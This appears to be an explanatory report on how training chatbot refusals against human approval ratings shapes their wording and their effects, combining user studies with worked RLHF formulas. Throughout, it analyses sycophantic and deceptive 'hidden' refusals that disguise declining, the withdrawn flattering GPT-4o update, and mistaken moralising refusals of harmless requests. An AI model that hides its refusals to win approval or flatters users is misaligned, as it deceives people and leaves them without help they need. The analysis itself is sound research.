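# Optimizing the wording of refusals against human approval ratings

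## What does it mean to tune a refusal for approval?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline requests that could lead to harm. A model may also decline because it lacks the information or tools for a task. Researchers call either response a refusal. Developers can also train how a model refuses, for example by collecting people's ratings of different refusals and training the model toward the wordings that score best.

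A man might ask a chatbot how to get past the passcode on his late father's phone, which holds the family photographs. If the model declines to give him instructions for breaking in, it could word the refusal in any of the following ways.

| Refusal | What the man reads |
|---|---|
| Plain refusal | "I won't give steps for getting past the passcode, because they would work just as well on a stolen phone and I can't tell the two cases apart. If the photos were backed up, the phone's maker may be able to release them to you. Ask its support team about access for relatives. You will need the death certificate and possibly a court order." |
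| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Sympathetic refusal | "I'm so sorry about your father. Those photos must mean a great deal to you, and I wish I could help you reach them. Sadly this isn't something I can do. Please be kind to yourself." |
| Hidden refusal | "Phones protect their contents in several ways, and what is possible depends on the model and its settings. It often helps to find out which version you have and to look at the options for that device." |

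The wordings are invented, but most of them follow types that researchers already use. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish direct refusals, which decline without elaboration, from refusals that give a reason and refusals that point to related information. The plain refusal above both gives a reason and points to related information. The hidden refusal is a poor example of what they call partial compliance, a deliberately vague or incomplete response that doesn't state that the model is refusing. A better example would include useful general information, but it still wouldn't mention that something is missing.

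### Decision and wording

All four responses reflect the same refusal decision, which is to give the man no instructions for bypassing the passcode. They differ in refusal wording, which covers the tone, any apology, the stated reason, any alternative offered, and how openly the request is refused. Counting the alternative as wording is a slightly awkward convention, since the alternative is the part of the plain refusal most likely to get the man his photographs.

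Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. Their scheme for classifying refusals first records whether the response delivers what the user asked for, then the reason it gives, then its wording. They judge compliance by what the response does, not what it announces, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway, or the reverse. By that rule, the hidden refusal counts as a refusal. They also sort reasons by whether they attribute the refusal to the model's inability, the provider's rules or the wrongness of the request. They suggest that the choice of reason may affect whether users revise what they are doing, distrust the model or simply rephrase.

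An experiment can easily vary the wording of a refusal while keeping the decision to refuse fixed. In a study of creative writers, *Beyond Compliance* (2026) prompted a model to refuse every request and varied only the tone and the explanations. One version was formal and apologetic, another was angry and critical, and another was encouraging.

Changing only the wording of refusals in training data can still change which requests a model refuses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced the single stock refusal sentence in a model's training data with 15 phrasings, some formal and some empathetic. They didn't change the accompanying explanations or which requests the data taught the model to refuse. The resulting models complied more often with harmless requests that look harmful.

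Training for a warmer tone may do the same. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), one large Llama model's refusals on a set of medical exam questions fell from 633 to 50 after such training, while a small Mistral model's refusals on trivia questions rose from 14 to 147. The researchers found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" and "I am unable", so they would miss refusals from a model that had learned to decline in softer words. Some of the change could therefore reflect how the models worded their refusals rather than how often they refused.

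Commercial releases often change both the wording of refusals and their frequency. When OpenAI replaced one of ChatGPT's most-used models in March 2026, it said that users had found the old one too quick to refuse and sometimes preachy. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) reports that the new model refuses and moralizes less. The company's example is a request for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. The older model began by saying it would not help with anything aimed at hitting a real target, then offered general physics. The newer one asked for the arrow's speed and the distance and went ahead with the calculations. If users like the new model better, the release alone doesn't show how much of that is due to politer refusals and how much to fewer refusals.

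### Rating, acceptance and outcome

Approval ratings, acceptance and outcomes are also easy to confuse. An approval rating is the score a person gives a response, or the choice they make between responses, soon after reading. Acceptance means the person treats the refusal as fair or settled, and does not argue, rephrase the request or try another source. The outcome is what happens afterwards to that person or to others, such as whether the man recovers the photographs or whether a thief gets into a stolen phone.

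Ratings are by far the easiest of these to collect. Zheng and colleagues had 480 people read pre-written responses and immediately score each one on seven-point scales for helpfulness, satisfaction, frustration and other measures. The participants were acting out motives the researchers had given them, so they had no unmet need of their own to take elsewhere, and the study could not have observed an outcome.

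People's responses to real refusals show that the three are only loosely related. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 people, a mix of mental health professionals and people who use chatbots for mental health support, and interviewed 16 of them. One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped and told him to seek help, but he later thought it had done the right thing. He would presumably have rated the refusal very low at the time. Another participant came to accept the refusal as a machine trying to be safe, but their need was still unmet ("I still felt like nobody could help me"). A third took the conversation to Google's Gemini.

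The survey also weakly supports this. Respondents rated the effects of example refusals on a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, and the average was 4.07 for long-term effects and 3.49 for short-term effects. These are people's guesses about effects, and most of the examples came from online complaints. But if the guesses are roughly right, ratings collected a minute after a refusal will be too low for some refusals that help people later.

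### How ratings become training

Ratings usually shape a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts with a model that can already hold a conversation. The model writes two or more responses to a request, and people say which they prefer. A rater comparing the bare refusal with the sympathetic one might well pick the sympathetic one.

Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and a response and outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the responses people chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. The reward model then scores responses in place of the raters, who could never read everything the language model writes in training. The language model repeatedly produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language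 model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

If raters preferred the refusal with condolences in most comparisons, the reward model will score condolences highly, even in refusals that no person rated, and training will make the language model offer them more often. This process doesn't measure whether the man got his photographs. A developer who wants that to count would have to measure it separately and add it to the training signal.

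In practice, developers combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weighting matters. In an update to GPT‑4o, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A few expert testers felt the updated model was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it in April 2025. The model flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI, the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this tendency.

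Tuning refusals for approval can also affect whether the model refuses at all. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 599 people in which participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. The paper gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850 and does not know. A rater may prefer a confident wrong answer to an admission of uncertainty, and a model trained on that preference would learn to guess. So a developer who tunes refusals for approval needs something else, such as a separate safety reward or a fixed rule, to keep the model refusing.

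### What can happen when ratings rise

Suppose the developer changes the wording of the model's refusals and the ratings go up, while the model declines exactly the same requests as before. Outcomes may have improved, stayed the same or got worse.

They improve if the model used to give the bare refusal and now gives the plain one. The man learns that the phone's maker may be able to release the photographs, sends in the death certificate and has a fair chance of getting them. In this case the higher rating reflects a benefit to him.

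They may not change at all if a sympathetic refusal replaces the bare one. The man may feel better treated and then do whatever he would have done anyway. Something similar happened in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. When refusals were rare, adding a short reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale, even though the participants' questions still went unanswered. The researchers had also assigned the reasons themselves, so the reasons didn't show why a model might really have declined. The gain has some value, since people generally prefer courtesy to curtness and are entitled to it, but it doesn't show developers that people were getting more of what they came for.

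Outcomes get worse if the hidden refusal replaces the plain one, because the man does not realise the model has turned him down. He looks up his version, considers his options, and perhaps keeps guessing passcodes until the phone erases itself, as some phones can after too many wrong attempts. The sympathetic refusal could harm him less noticeably, by leaving him with the impression that nothing can be done. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed described soft refusals as "camouflaged" and said she preferred hard ones, because then she at least knew that something she had written was triggering the system.

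So even when the decision to refuse is fixed, the wording affects the outcome, because it changes what people know and how they feel, and therefore what they do next. This can also be a reason to word a refusal kindly. Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that when a chatbot abruptly breaks off an emotional conversation, the user may feel rejected or ashamed and become less willing to seek help from anyone. They propose that the model instead acknowledge the person's feelings, explain the limit and work out a next step with them. This is a hypothesis, and they have no results yet. If they are right, sympathy in these conversations helps keep people willing to seek help, so a less sympathetic refusal would be worse.

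### Why acceptance is ambiguous

Acceptance of a refusal is desirable only if the refusal was right, although it might seem a better target than ratings because it concerns what people do.

| | The person accepts | The person contests |
|---|---|---|
| **The refusal was right** | A thief gives up on the stolen phone | The thief rewords the request until some system gives way |
| **The refusal was mistaken** | Someone with a harmless need goes without | The person rephrases, complains or asks elsewhere, and may get the help after all |

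Mistaken refusals are common enough to matter. One man told Tang and colleagues that he had mentioned to a model that a single drink now made him tired, which it never had when he was young. The model replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He was understandably annoyed. A warmer refusal that expressed concern for his health might have left him content, but he still would not have had the conversation he wanted.

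A person soothed in this way stops contesting the refusal. That is a loss for the developer as well as the person, because complaints are one way developers find their mistakes. In its account of its March 2026 release, OpenAI credits user feedback with showing that the previous model refused questions it could safely have answered. Wording that soothes people would probably reduce complaints about mistaken refusals as well as correct ones, and the developer would take the drop for progress. To learn anything from acceptance, someone has to judge separately whether each refusal was right.

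Tuning a refusal for approval carries a risk of sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the word for a model that pursues human approval, shaping its responses "to look preferable, rather than actually improving the responses". Such a model pleases users at the expense of accuracy, sound judgement or the users' own interests. A model can do this even while refusing a request, by keeping to its decision but choosing the words users will like best. The sympathetic and hidden refusals show what that could look like. The question is whether training refusals on approval ratings helps the people who are refused or only makes them more willing to accept the refusal.

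There is little direct evidence on this. Nahar and colleagues leave people's later behaviour and task completion to future work. Researchers have, however, measured in some detail which refusals people like.

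## Which refusals do people rate highest, and how do models refuse today?

The most detailed comparison of refusal wordings comes from Zheng and colleagues, who used 20 short requests that could be harmless or not, depending on why someone asked. One request was for the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone. Some participants read that they were helping a relative who had accidentally deleted family photos and messages. Others read that they wanted to get someone else's texts and expose private conversations.

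Each of the 480 participants, all US residents, read eight requests, each with a motive and a response, which gave 3,840 rated responses. Four of the eight responses answered the request in full. The other four were refusals, one of each kind: direct, explained, redirecting to related information, and partial compliance. A partial compliance response "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and never states that the model is refusing.

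### The best-rated refusal

Participants preferred full compliance to every kind of refusal, whatever their motive. Among the refusals, they rated partial compliance highest by a wide margin. The table shows the average scores for full compliance on seven-point scales and, below them, how many points higher or lower each kind of refusal scored.

| Response | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration | How far the model complied |
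|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 | (baseline) |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 | −1.34 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 | −3.39 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 | −3.13 |
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 | −4.18 |

On every positive measure, partial compliance lowered ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Satisfaction averaged about 4.1 after partial compliance, just above the middle of the scale, and about 2.1 after a direct refusal.

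The last column suggests why. Participants thought a direct refusal complied with their request far less than a full answer did, but they put partial compliance, the best-rated refusal in the study, only 1.34 points below a full answer. Many of them seem to have taken it for a limited answer. Zheng and colleagues designed the strategy to create an "illusion of compliance", and the scores fit that aim. They didn't ask whether participants had noticed a refusal, so nobody knows how many did.

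The transparency scores are odd for the same reason. Partial compliance scored slightly higher than an explained refusal, even though an explained refusal tells the reader that the model has declined and why, and partial compliance conceals both. The survey asked how transparent the response seemed about what to disclose, and people can't mark a response down for hiding something they don't know about. A transparency rating can't show whether partial compliance deceives the user.

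A more innocent explanation for the high scores is that partial compliance gives people some information. A participant who asked about recovering messages and got a few general remarks on backups had at least learned something. Separating the two explanations would have required a response that gave the same general information and also said openly that it had left something out, and the experiment didn't include one. Redirection comes closest, and it lowered satisfaction almost twice as much as partial compliance did. But a redirection could consist of little more than an offer to suggest some resources, so it probably differed from partial compliance in giving less information as well as in refusing openly. The study therefore doesn't show whether honesty about a refusal lowers ratings.

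### Whether the refusal was right made little difference

Participants in this experiment rated refusals barely more favorably when they had no legitimate reason to ask. The kind of response explained about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, while the participant's motive explained about 0.04%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about what a model should do depend on what it actually does.

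Adding up the coefficients in their more detailed regression gives ratings relative to how innocent participants rated full compliance. Participants with a bad motive rated full compliance only 0.31 points less appropriate than that baseline, but rated a direct refusal 1.97 points less appropriate. So people playing someone with harmful intentions thought it more ethical for the model to help them than to refuse flatly.

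The data don't fully support the conclusion that beliefs shifted. Participants judged how appropriate a response was after reading it, so they may have marked down curt responses without changing their minds about what the model should have done. The requests were also very mild. One was "How do vaccines work?", with the bad motive of writing a speech against vaccines. Refusing to explain vaccines is arguably wrong whoever asks, since the explanation is in any textbook. For mild requests like these, the ratings contain almost no information about whether the model was right to refuse. People might judge quite differently if the request were for instructions to make a weapon.

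Partial compliance hides a difference in satisfaction that would help developers find mistaken refusals. Zheng and colleagues say that people with bad motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with innocent ones. They base this on separate regression terms, but the terms only make sense when added together, because in their design the motive and the response jointly determine whether a refusal was warranted. On satisfaction, the totals show the opposite for direct refusals, which left innocent participants 3.94 points below the baseline and participants with a bad motive 3.28 points below it. After partial compliance, the two groups were almost equal, at 1.56 and 1.58 points below the baseline.

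### Almost any answer beats a refusal

Unlike the participants in that experiment, who were acting out motives, users of the website Chatbot Arena ask their own questions. They type a prompt, read answers from two models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) labelled 3,500 responses by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to sort the responses in 49,938 comparisons.

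Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons. Refusals that cited a technical limit, such as having no access to live data, won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Against ordinary answers, the two kinds of refusal won 13% and 4%. Pasch suggests that people may see a technical limit as a fact about the system and an ethical refusal as a judgement of them.

These votes mostly reflect the decision to refuse. A user who sees one model refuse a request that another fulfils has little reason to vote for the refusal, however well it is worded. Voters did take some account of whether a refusal was warranted. About 70% of the ethical refusals answered prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as harmful, including light jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Those refusals won 7% of the time, against 11% for refusals of flagged prompts and 15% for refusals of prompts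 about illegal activity, so even the most successful group usually lost or tied. A reward model trained only on votes like these would penalise nearly all refusals.

Pasch also looked at responses that voice an ethical concern and then attempt the task. They won 27% of the time against ordinary answers, compared with 4% for ethical refusals, which suggests that people can put up with a model stating its reservations if they still get something useful. But these responses usually attempt the whole task, so they don't provide the comparison missing from the experiment by Zheng and colleagues.

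People prefer an answer to a refusal even when they can tell the answer is poor. In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants preferred false answers to refusals. Each participant read 18 responses to factual questions, and in four of the five groups, two or four of these were refusals for lack of information. On a five-point scale, false answers scored about 0.75 points lower than true ones, while refusals scored about 1.9 points lower than answers in general.

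After the 18 responses, participants rated the system as a whole for qualities such as warmth, competence and trustworthiness. A system that had declined four questions did about as well as one that had answered everything, with no significant difference between them. Refusals therefore seem to hurt approval a lot when developers collect ratings of single responses, which are the usual material for training, but hardly at all when they collect ratings at the end of a session.

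The one exception was people who scored high on the need for cognitive closure, which means they want definite answers and dislike uncertainty. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above the average for the systems that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, so the people whose ratings would push a model hardest to stop refusing were also more likely to be misled by its false answers.

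### Reasons, alternatives and tone

The clearest finding is that people dislike bare refusals. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) reports two studies, one on requests beyond a model's technical abilities and one on requests that its policies rule out. The studies compared a brief refusal that gave no reason with three other styles, called factual, opinionated and diverting. Participants found the brief refusal the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style, in which the model suggests something else the person could do.

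Zheng and colleagues tested some of these styles and found a slightly different order. Explained refusals and redirections scored almost the same on satisfaction, but explained refusals scored clearly higher on transparency. It is unclear from the two studies whether giving a reason or offering an alternative raises ratings more, but in both, refusals that did either were rated higher than refusals that did neither.

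The Chatbot Arena votes fit this. Among ethical refusals, Pasch found that a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher, a large gain when the average is 8%. Refusals that stuck more closely to the subject of the prompt also did a little better. Pasch takes this as a sign that people value reasons, alternatives and evident effort. But length is a crude measure of these, since a long refusal might name the office that can help or spend three sentences on regret. People also tend to prefer longer responses in general. For technical refusals, length made no significant difference.

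Explanations also seem to help less when people see more refusals. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the short reasons raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when people saw two refusals in 18 responses. When they saw four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that was not statistically significant. Repetition may be part of the cause, since there were only two stock reasons and participants who saw four refusals read each one twice. Even the larger gain left satisfaction near the bottom of the scale, and the reasons did not improve ratings of the system as a whole. None of these experiments distinguishes informative reasons from ones that only sound informative.

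Tone is harder to generalise about, because people want opposite things. In *Beyond Compliance*, the study of creative writers, 22 participants brought their unfinished work and their usual requests, such as drafting an outline or polishing a paragraph. The model carried out the requests, and then the researchers had it refuse the same ones in several tones. Some writers wanted a plain, tool-like refusal and found encouragement unnecessary, while others liked to feel that the model cared. The harshest version accused writers of laziness. Some found this too personal, but others said this kind of provocation made them want to take up the challenge. An average rating would hide these differences. The writers agreed much more about content, and mostly wanted both an explanation and suggestions for what to do without AI.

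*Beyond Compliance* also defines acceptance as willingness to reflect on when to use AI and when to use something else, instead of ignoring the refusal or getting round it with another system. This is stricter than the ordinary sense of the word, because a writer who gave up without reflecting would not count. One writer who did reflect had planned to edit whatever the model produced, but decided to look for other people's experiences first to make the story more realistic. Another, who had asked for feedback on a story about a real religion, began to wonder whether the model might lead them to write something their readers would dislike.

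Whether writers accepted a refusal depended largely on whether its reasons matched what they already believed about writing. A writer who valued self-reliance welcomed being told they would learn more by doing the work themselves, while one who regarded a grammar check as a job for a computer saw only an obstruction. As in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the researchers had chosen the kinds of reason in advance, and the writers had just watched the model do the tasks it now declined. Their acceptance therefore shows only that the reasons persuaded them, not that the refusals benefited them.

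### None of these studies measured an outcome

None of these researchers followed people after the refusal to see whether they got what they needed or whether anyone avoided harm. Pasch had only votes, Wester and colleagues measured how people perceived the refusals, and Zheng and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues collected their ratings in a single sitting. The creative writers talked about their plans, usually for two or three hours, but the researchers did not check later whether anyone had carried them out or written anything better.

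The survey by Zheng and colleagues came closest to measuring later behaviour by asking people to rate how likely they were to keep using the chatbot. Partial compliance lowered that rating by 1.21 points and direct refusals lowered it by 2.98. A company would reasonably care about this difference, but the ratings only forecast whether customers will return, and someone who wrongly thinks he has received all the help available may well do so.

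Tang and colleagues argue that researchers should treat a refusal as an experience that extends beyond a single exchange. Their interviews with people who use chatbots for mental health support at least cover what those people remember happening after a refusal.

### How models refuse now

If developers had already tuned refusals to suit these preferences, current models would probably refuse gently, vaguely and apologetically. To see how models actually refuse, Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful requests, in 14 categories from violent crime to specialised advice, to 16 models from six families, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's. They classified the 3,200 responses using their three layers of compliance, reason and wording. The wording layer also records apologies, sympathy and offers of other help.

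Another model, GPT‑5.5, did most of the classifying. On 100 responses that two of the researchers had labelled, it agreed with them 95% of the time on whether the model had complied and about 94% of the time on the reason. It was less reliable on subtle features, such as whether a suggested alternative implied that the request was wrong.

The models failed to comply in 77% of cases. Of these refusals, 90% were explicit. About 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none, 6% cited the provider's rules and 1% cited inability. The models never hedged, and they explained before refusing only 3% of the time. They often condemned the request. People usually turn each other down quite differently, with many apologies and excuses.

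Most bare refusals came from three older models. GPT‑4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, gave an ethical reason in 92%. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and those from early 2026 did so in 0–4%. The larger of the study's two Qwen models, which come from another developer, still apologised in 61% of its refusals.

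An earlier analysis by Zappavigna (2025), *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, found that chatbots' refusals opened apologetically, then regulated users' moral values. Refusals from the two companies' models now largely omit the apology but still include moral judgement.

The table sets these habits beside the ratings.

| Feature of the refusal | How people rated it | How often models do it |
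|---|---|---|
| Refuses openly | Well below partial compliance (Zheng and colleagues) | 90% of refusals |
| Gives an ethical reason | Ethical refusals won fewer votes than technical ones (Pasch) | 70% |
| Gives no reason | Worst of all (Zheng and colleagues; Wester and colleagues) | 23%, mostly from three older models |
| Suggests something else | Generally appreciated (Wester and colleagues) | 55% offer other help, 39% provide some |
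| Apologises | The rating studies did not isolate it | 0–4% in early‑2026 OpenAI and Anthropic models |

Refusals that still express sympathy aren't always kind. One user in the data asked where to stab someone to paralyse them. Claude Sonnet 3.7 apologised, refused, and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts about harming others. The classification counts this as empathy, but Li and colleagues point out that it also implies the user may be ill. The models were most sympathetic when responding to requests about suicide and self-harm, yet about 40% of those refusals still presented the request or its intent as wrong. Clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude towards people in that position, and Li and colleagues worry that such refusals could add to their shame, though they did not test this.

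### Are refusals already tuned to please?

This evidence suggests that current models mostly don't refuse in the way people prefer, at least when requests are plainly harmful. They usually refuse openly and on moral grounds, which is close to what raters liked least. They rarely use partial compliance, which raters liked best. Zheng and colleagues tested nine models and found that partial compliance was the strategy they used least when the prompt revealed a malicious motive. Li and colleagues' figure of 4% for partial compliance is not comparable, because they use the term for responses that deliver a recognisable part of what the user asked for. Vague responses of the sort Zheng and colleagues studied would probably fall mostly among the 10% of refusals that Li and colleagues call implicit.

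Some of the changes match what people like. Newer models give reasons where older ones gave none, and many refusals now come with other help. Li and colleagues connect the second change with safe completion, in which the model tries to meet the user's underlying need without giving harmful details. Both changes could benefit users as well as please them, so they are poor evidence of sycophancy.

The decline in apologies is harder to interpret. It looks like a move away from pleasing people, and Li and colleagues ask whether developers intended it or whether it is a side effect of other training. But if users had grown tired of constant apologies, dropping them would have raised approval. No published ratings settle this. OpenAI says the model it released in March 2026 moralises less, which seems to conflict with the finding that refusals by the company's models have become more judgemental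 since GPT‑4o. Both could be right, since OpenAI was comparing the model with its immediate predecessor and was discussing questions that the model could safely answer.

That difference in requests limits what these measurements can rule out. A developer has good reason to keep a model's refusals firm when someone asks how to hurt people. If approval has shaped refusals, the effect should be easier to find in cases that Li and colleagues did not set out to sample: ambiguous requests, emotional conversations, and questions the model doesn't know the answer to.

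Reward models may explain why hidden refusals remain rare. Zheng and colleagues had five public reward models, and GPT‑4o as a judge, score the same sets of responses. The models often scored partial compliance lowest of all the refusals. Several ranked direct refusals first when the prompt stated a malicious motive. They were far from consistent, though, and two ranked full compliance first on overtly harmful requests whatever the motive.

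Models trained to predict human preferences disagree with the people in the experiment, probably because the people whose ratings trained the models had a different task. Raters asked by a developer to pick the safer response tend to choose a clear refusal, while people in the user's position tend to prefer a vague response that seems to help. Zheng and colleagues treat this gap as a fault in current training and recommend partial compliance as a design for refusals. If a developer followed that advice and retrained the reward model on users' ratings, this would remove one of the things that now discourage models from hiding their refusals.

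## Why can training on ratings favour wording that only pleases?

If a developer retrained a reward model on users' ratings of refusals, the language model's refusals would move towards whatever those users rated highly. Two formulas would determine how far, one turning people's choices into a reward and the other turning that reward into behaviour.

### From choices to a reward

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for scoring things from paired comparisons. For a request x and two responses y and y′, it gives the probability that a person prefers y:

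P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Here r(x, y) is the reward, a single number for how much raters like response y to request x. The function σ turns the gap between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance, a lead of 0.8 gives the higher-scoring one about 69%, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. Developers fit r so that these probabilities match the choices people made. Adding 10 to every reward would not change the probabilities, because the gaps would stay the same.

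Suppose raters chose the hidden refusal over the plain one 69% of the time in the case of the father's phone. Training would lead the reward model to score the hidden refusal 0.8 higher, whether the raters found it more useful or simply hadn't noticed that it was a refusal.

### From a reward to behaviour

The developer then trains the language model to earn a high reward without straying too far from where it started. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write it in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training looks for the model π that maximises

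(mean reward under π) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

For a given request, π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives response y, and π₀(y) is the same probability for the base model, the model before this training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The positive number β sets the strength of the optimization, and a larger β means a smaller penalty for moving away from the base model.

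The best possible π has a simple form:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(β r(x, y)) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) gives the derivation. Per unit of probability, making response y slightly more likely raises the mean reward by r(x, y) and the divergence penalty by (1/β) × (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1). At the optimum, the net gain must be the same for every response, because otherwise shifting probability from one to another would improve the total. So log(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals β r(x, y) plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula. Many papers, including *EXACT*, put β in front of the divergence instead, so their exponent is r/β.

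*FestDPO* (2026) shows that direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same optimum as classic RLHF if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the formula for this optimum also holds when the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness, though practical algorithms only approximate it.

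### Four refusals under training

The four refusals to the man with the phone can illustrate what this does when the decision to refuse is fixed. The numbers below are invented. "Rating" is the reward on the Bradley–Terry scale, and "safe help" means the man finds a legitimate way to get his photographs, such as the phone maker's process for relatives.

| Refusal | Base probability | Rating | Chance of safe help | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 3 |
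|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Bare | 0.30 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Sympathetic | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Hidden | 0.10 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

As β increases from 0 to 1 to 3, the mean rating rises from 0.58 to 0.78 to 1.10, while the overall chance of safe help falls from 0.31 to 0.29 to 0.20. The model refuses every time at all three values, so a developer who tracked only ratings and the refusal rate would see only an improvement.

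The loss at β = 1 would be hard to find even for a developer who looked. They would need to follow up with roughly 8,000 people under each version of the model to reliably detect a fall from 31% to 29%, but could detect the rise in ratings with a far smaller sample.

Suppose raters swapped their scores for the plain and hidden refusals, giving 1.4 to the plain one and 0.6 to the hidden one. The chance of safe help would then rise from 0.31 to 0.38 at β = 1, and reach 0.45 at β = 3. The algorithm, its strength and the available refusals are unchanged, so whether training harms the man depends on what the raters reward, not just on whether a developer optimizes for ratings.

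### Which traits spread

Shapira and colleagues worked out in general which traits this kind of training makes more common. They were interested in models that agree with users' false beliefs, for example by confirming someone's guess that muscle turns into fat without exercise. Their first theorem, however, covers any trait g(x, y) whose values stay within fixed limits. Applying it to refusal wording is an extension that they don't make themselves. For a given request, it says:

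(mean of g after training) − (mean of g before) = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the base model's responses, and it is positive when responses with more of the trait tend to have a higher exponentiated reward, exp(βr). Since Z is always positive, a trait becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive. If g is 1 for the hidden refusal and 0 for the other responses, then at β = 1 the covariance is 0.208 and Z is 1.978, so the hidden refusal's probability rises by 0.105, from 0.10 to just over 0.20. If g is instead the chance of safe help, the covariance is −0.039 and that chance falls by 0.02.

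For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the shift is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of base responses that have it, so training can't change that share by much when the base model almost never shows the trait. If the hidden refusal started at one in a thousand instead of one in ten, and the others kept their relative shares, it would reach only about nine in a thousand at β = 3. This is somewhat reassuring for plainly harmful requests, which current models refuse openly, but less so for ambiguous requests, where nobody has measured the starting share as carefully.

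When optimization is weak, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so a trait spreads if the responses that have it earn a higher average reward than those that lack it. In the example, the plain refusal's rating of 0.6 is slightly above the others' average of 0.57, so at β = 0.1 its share rises from 0.4000 to 0.4004. At β = 1, however, its share falls to 0.37, because the exponential gives more weight to the highest ratings as β grows, and the hidden refusal receives those ratings. A developer who ran a pilot at β = 0.1 could therefore conclude that training favours plain refusals, when a full run at β = 3 would cut their share by more than half.

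Developers can also use a reward model without further training through best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N responses and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Shapira and colleagues show that, if there are no ties for the top score, the change in a trait g is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the fraction of base responses that score no higher than a given response. As with β, a larger N puts more weight on the highest-scoring responses. In the example, best-of-4 delivers the hidden refusal whenever at least one of the four drafts contains it, which happens 34% of the time, and the chance of safe help drops to 0.24. With 16 drafts, the figures are 81% and 0.12.

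### How raters' mistakes enter the reward

Optimization only amplifies existing differences in reward, so if a reward model trained on people's choices favours wording that only pleases, the cause must be those choices or how the model learns from them. Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to comparisons between a response with a given trait and one without it. They calculate the log-odds that raters choose the response with the trait, averaged over these pairs. If people choose as Bradley–Terry assumes and the data are unlimited, this average equals the difference in mean reward between responses with and without the trait. When the model fits people's choices imperfectly, a positive average still guarantees a positive difference, as long as the average is large enough relative to the error.

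Hidden refusals can win most comparisons with open ones and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose nine in ten hidden refusals beat an open one 60% of the time, and the rest are so vague that they win only 1% of the time. The average log-odds are then −0.09, so very weak training would make hidden refusals rarer. But if all the open refusals earn the same reward, training at β = 1 would make hidden refusals more common, because the model can drop the vague ones and keep the ones raters prefer. Raters who catch only the worst examples mostly teach the model to avoid those.

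Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters favour the wrong response because it feels more supportive, and others because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Refusals might show a similar effect, since the person who wanted the passcode instructions has more reason than a hired rater to enjoy a response that seems to help. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may also rely on superficial features.

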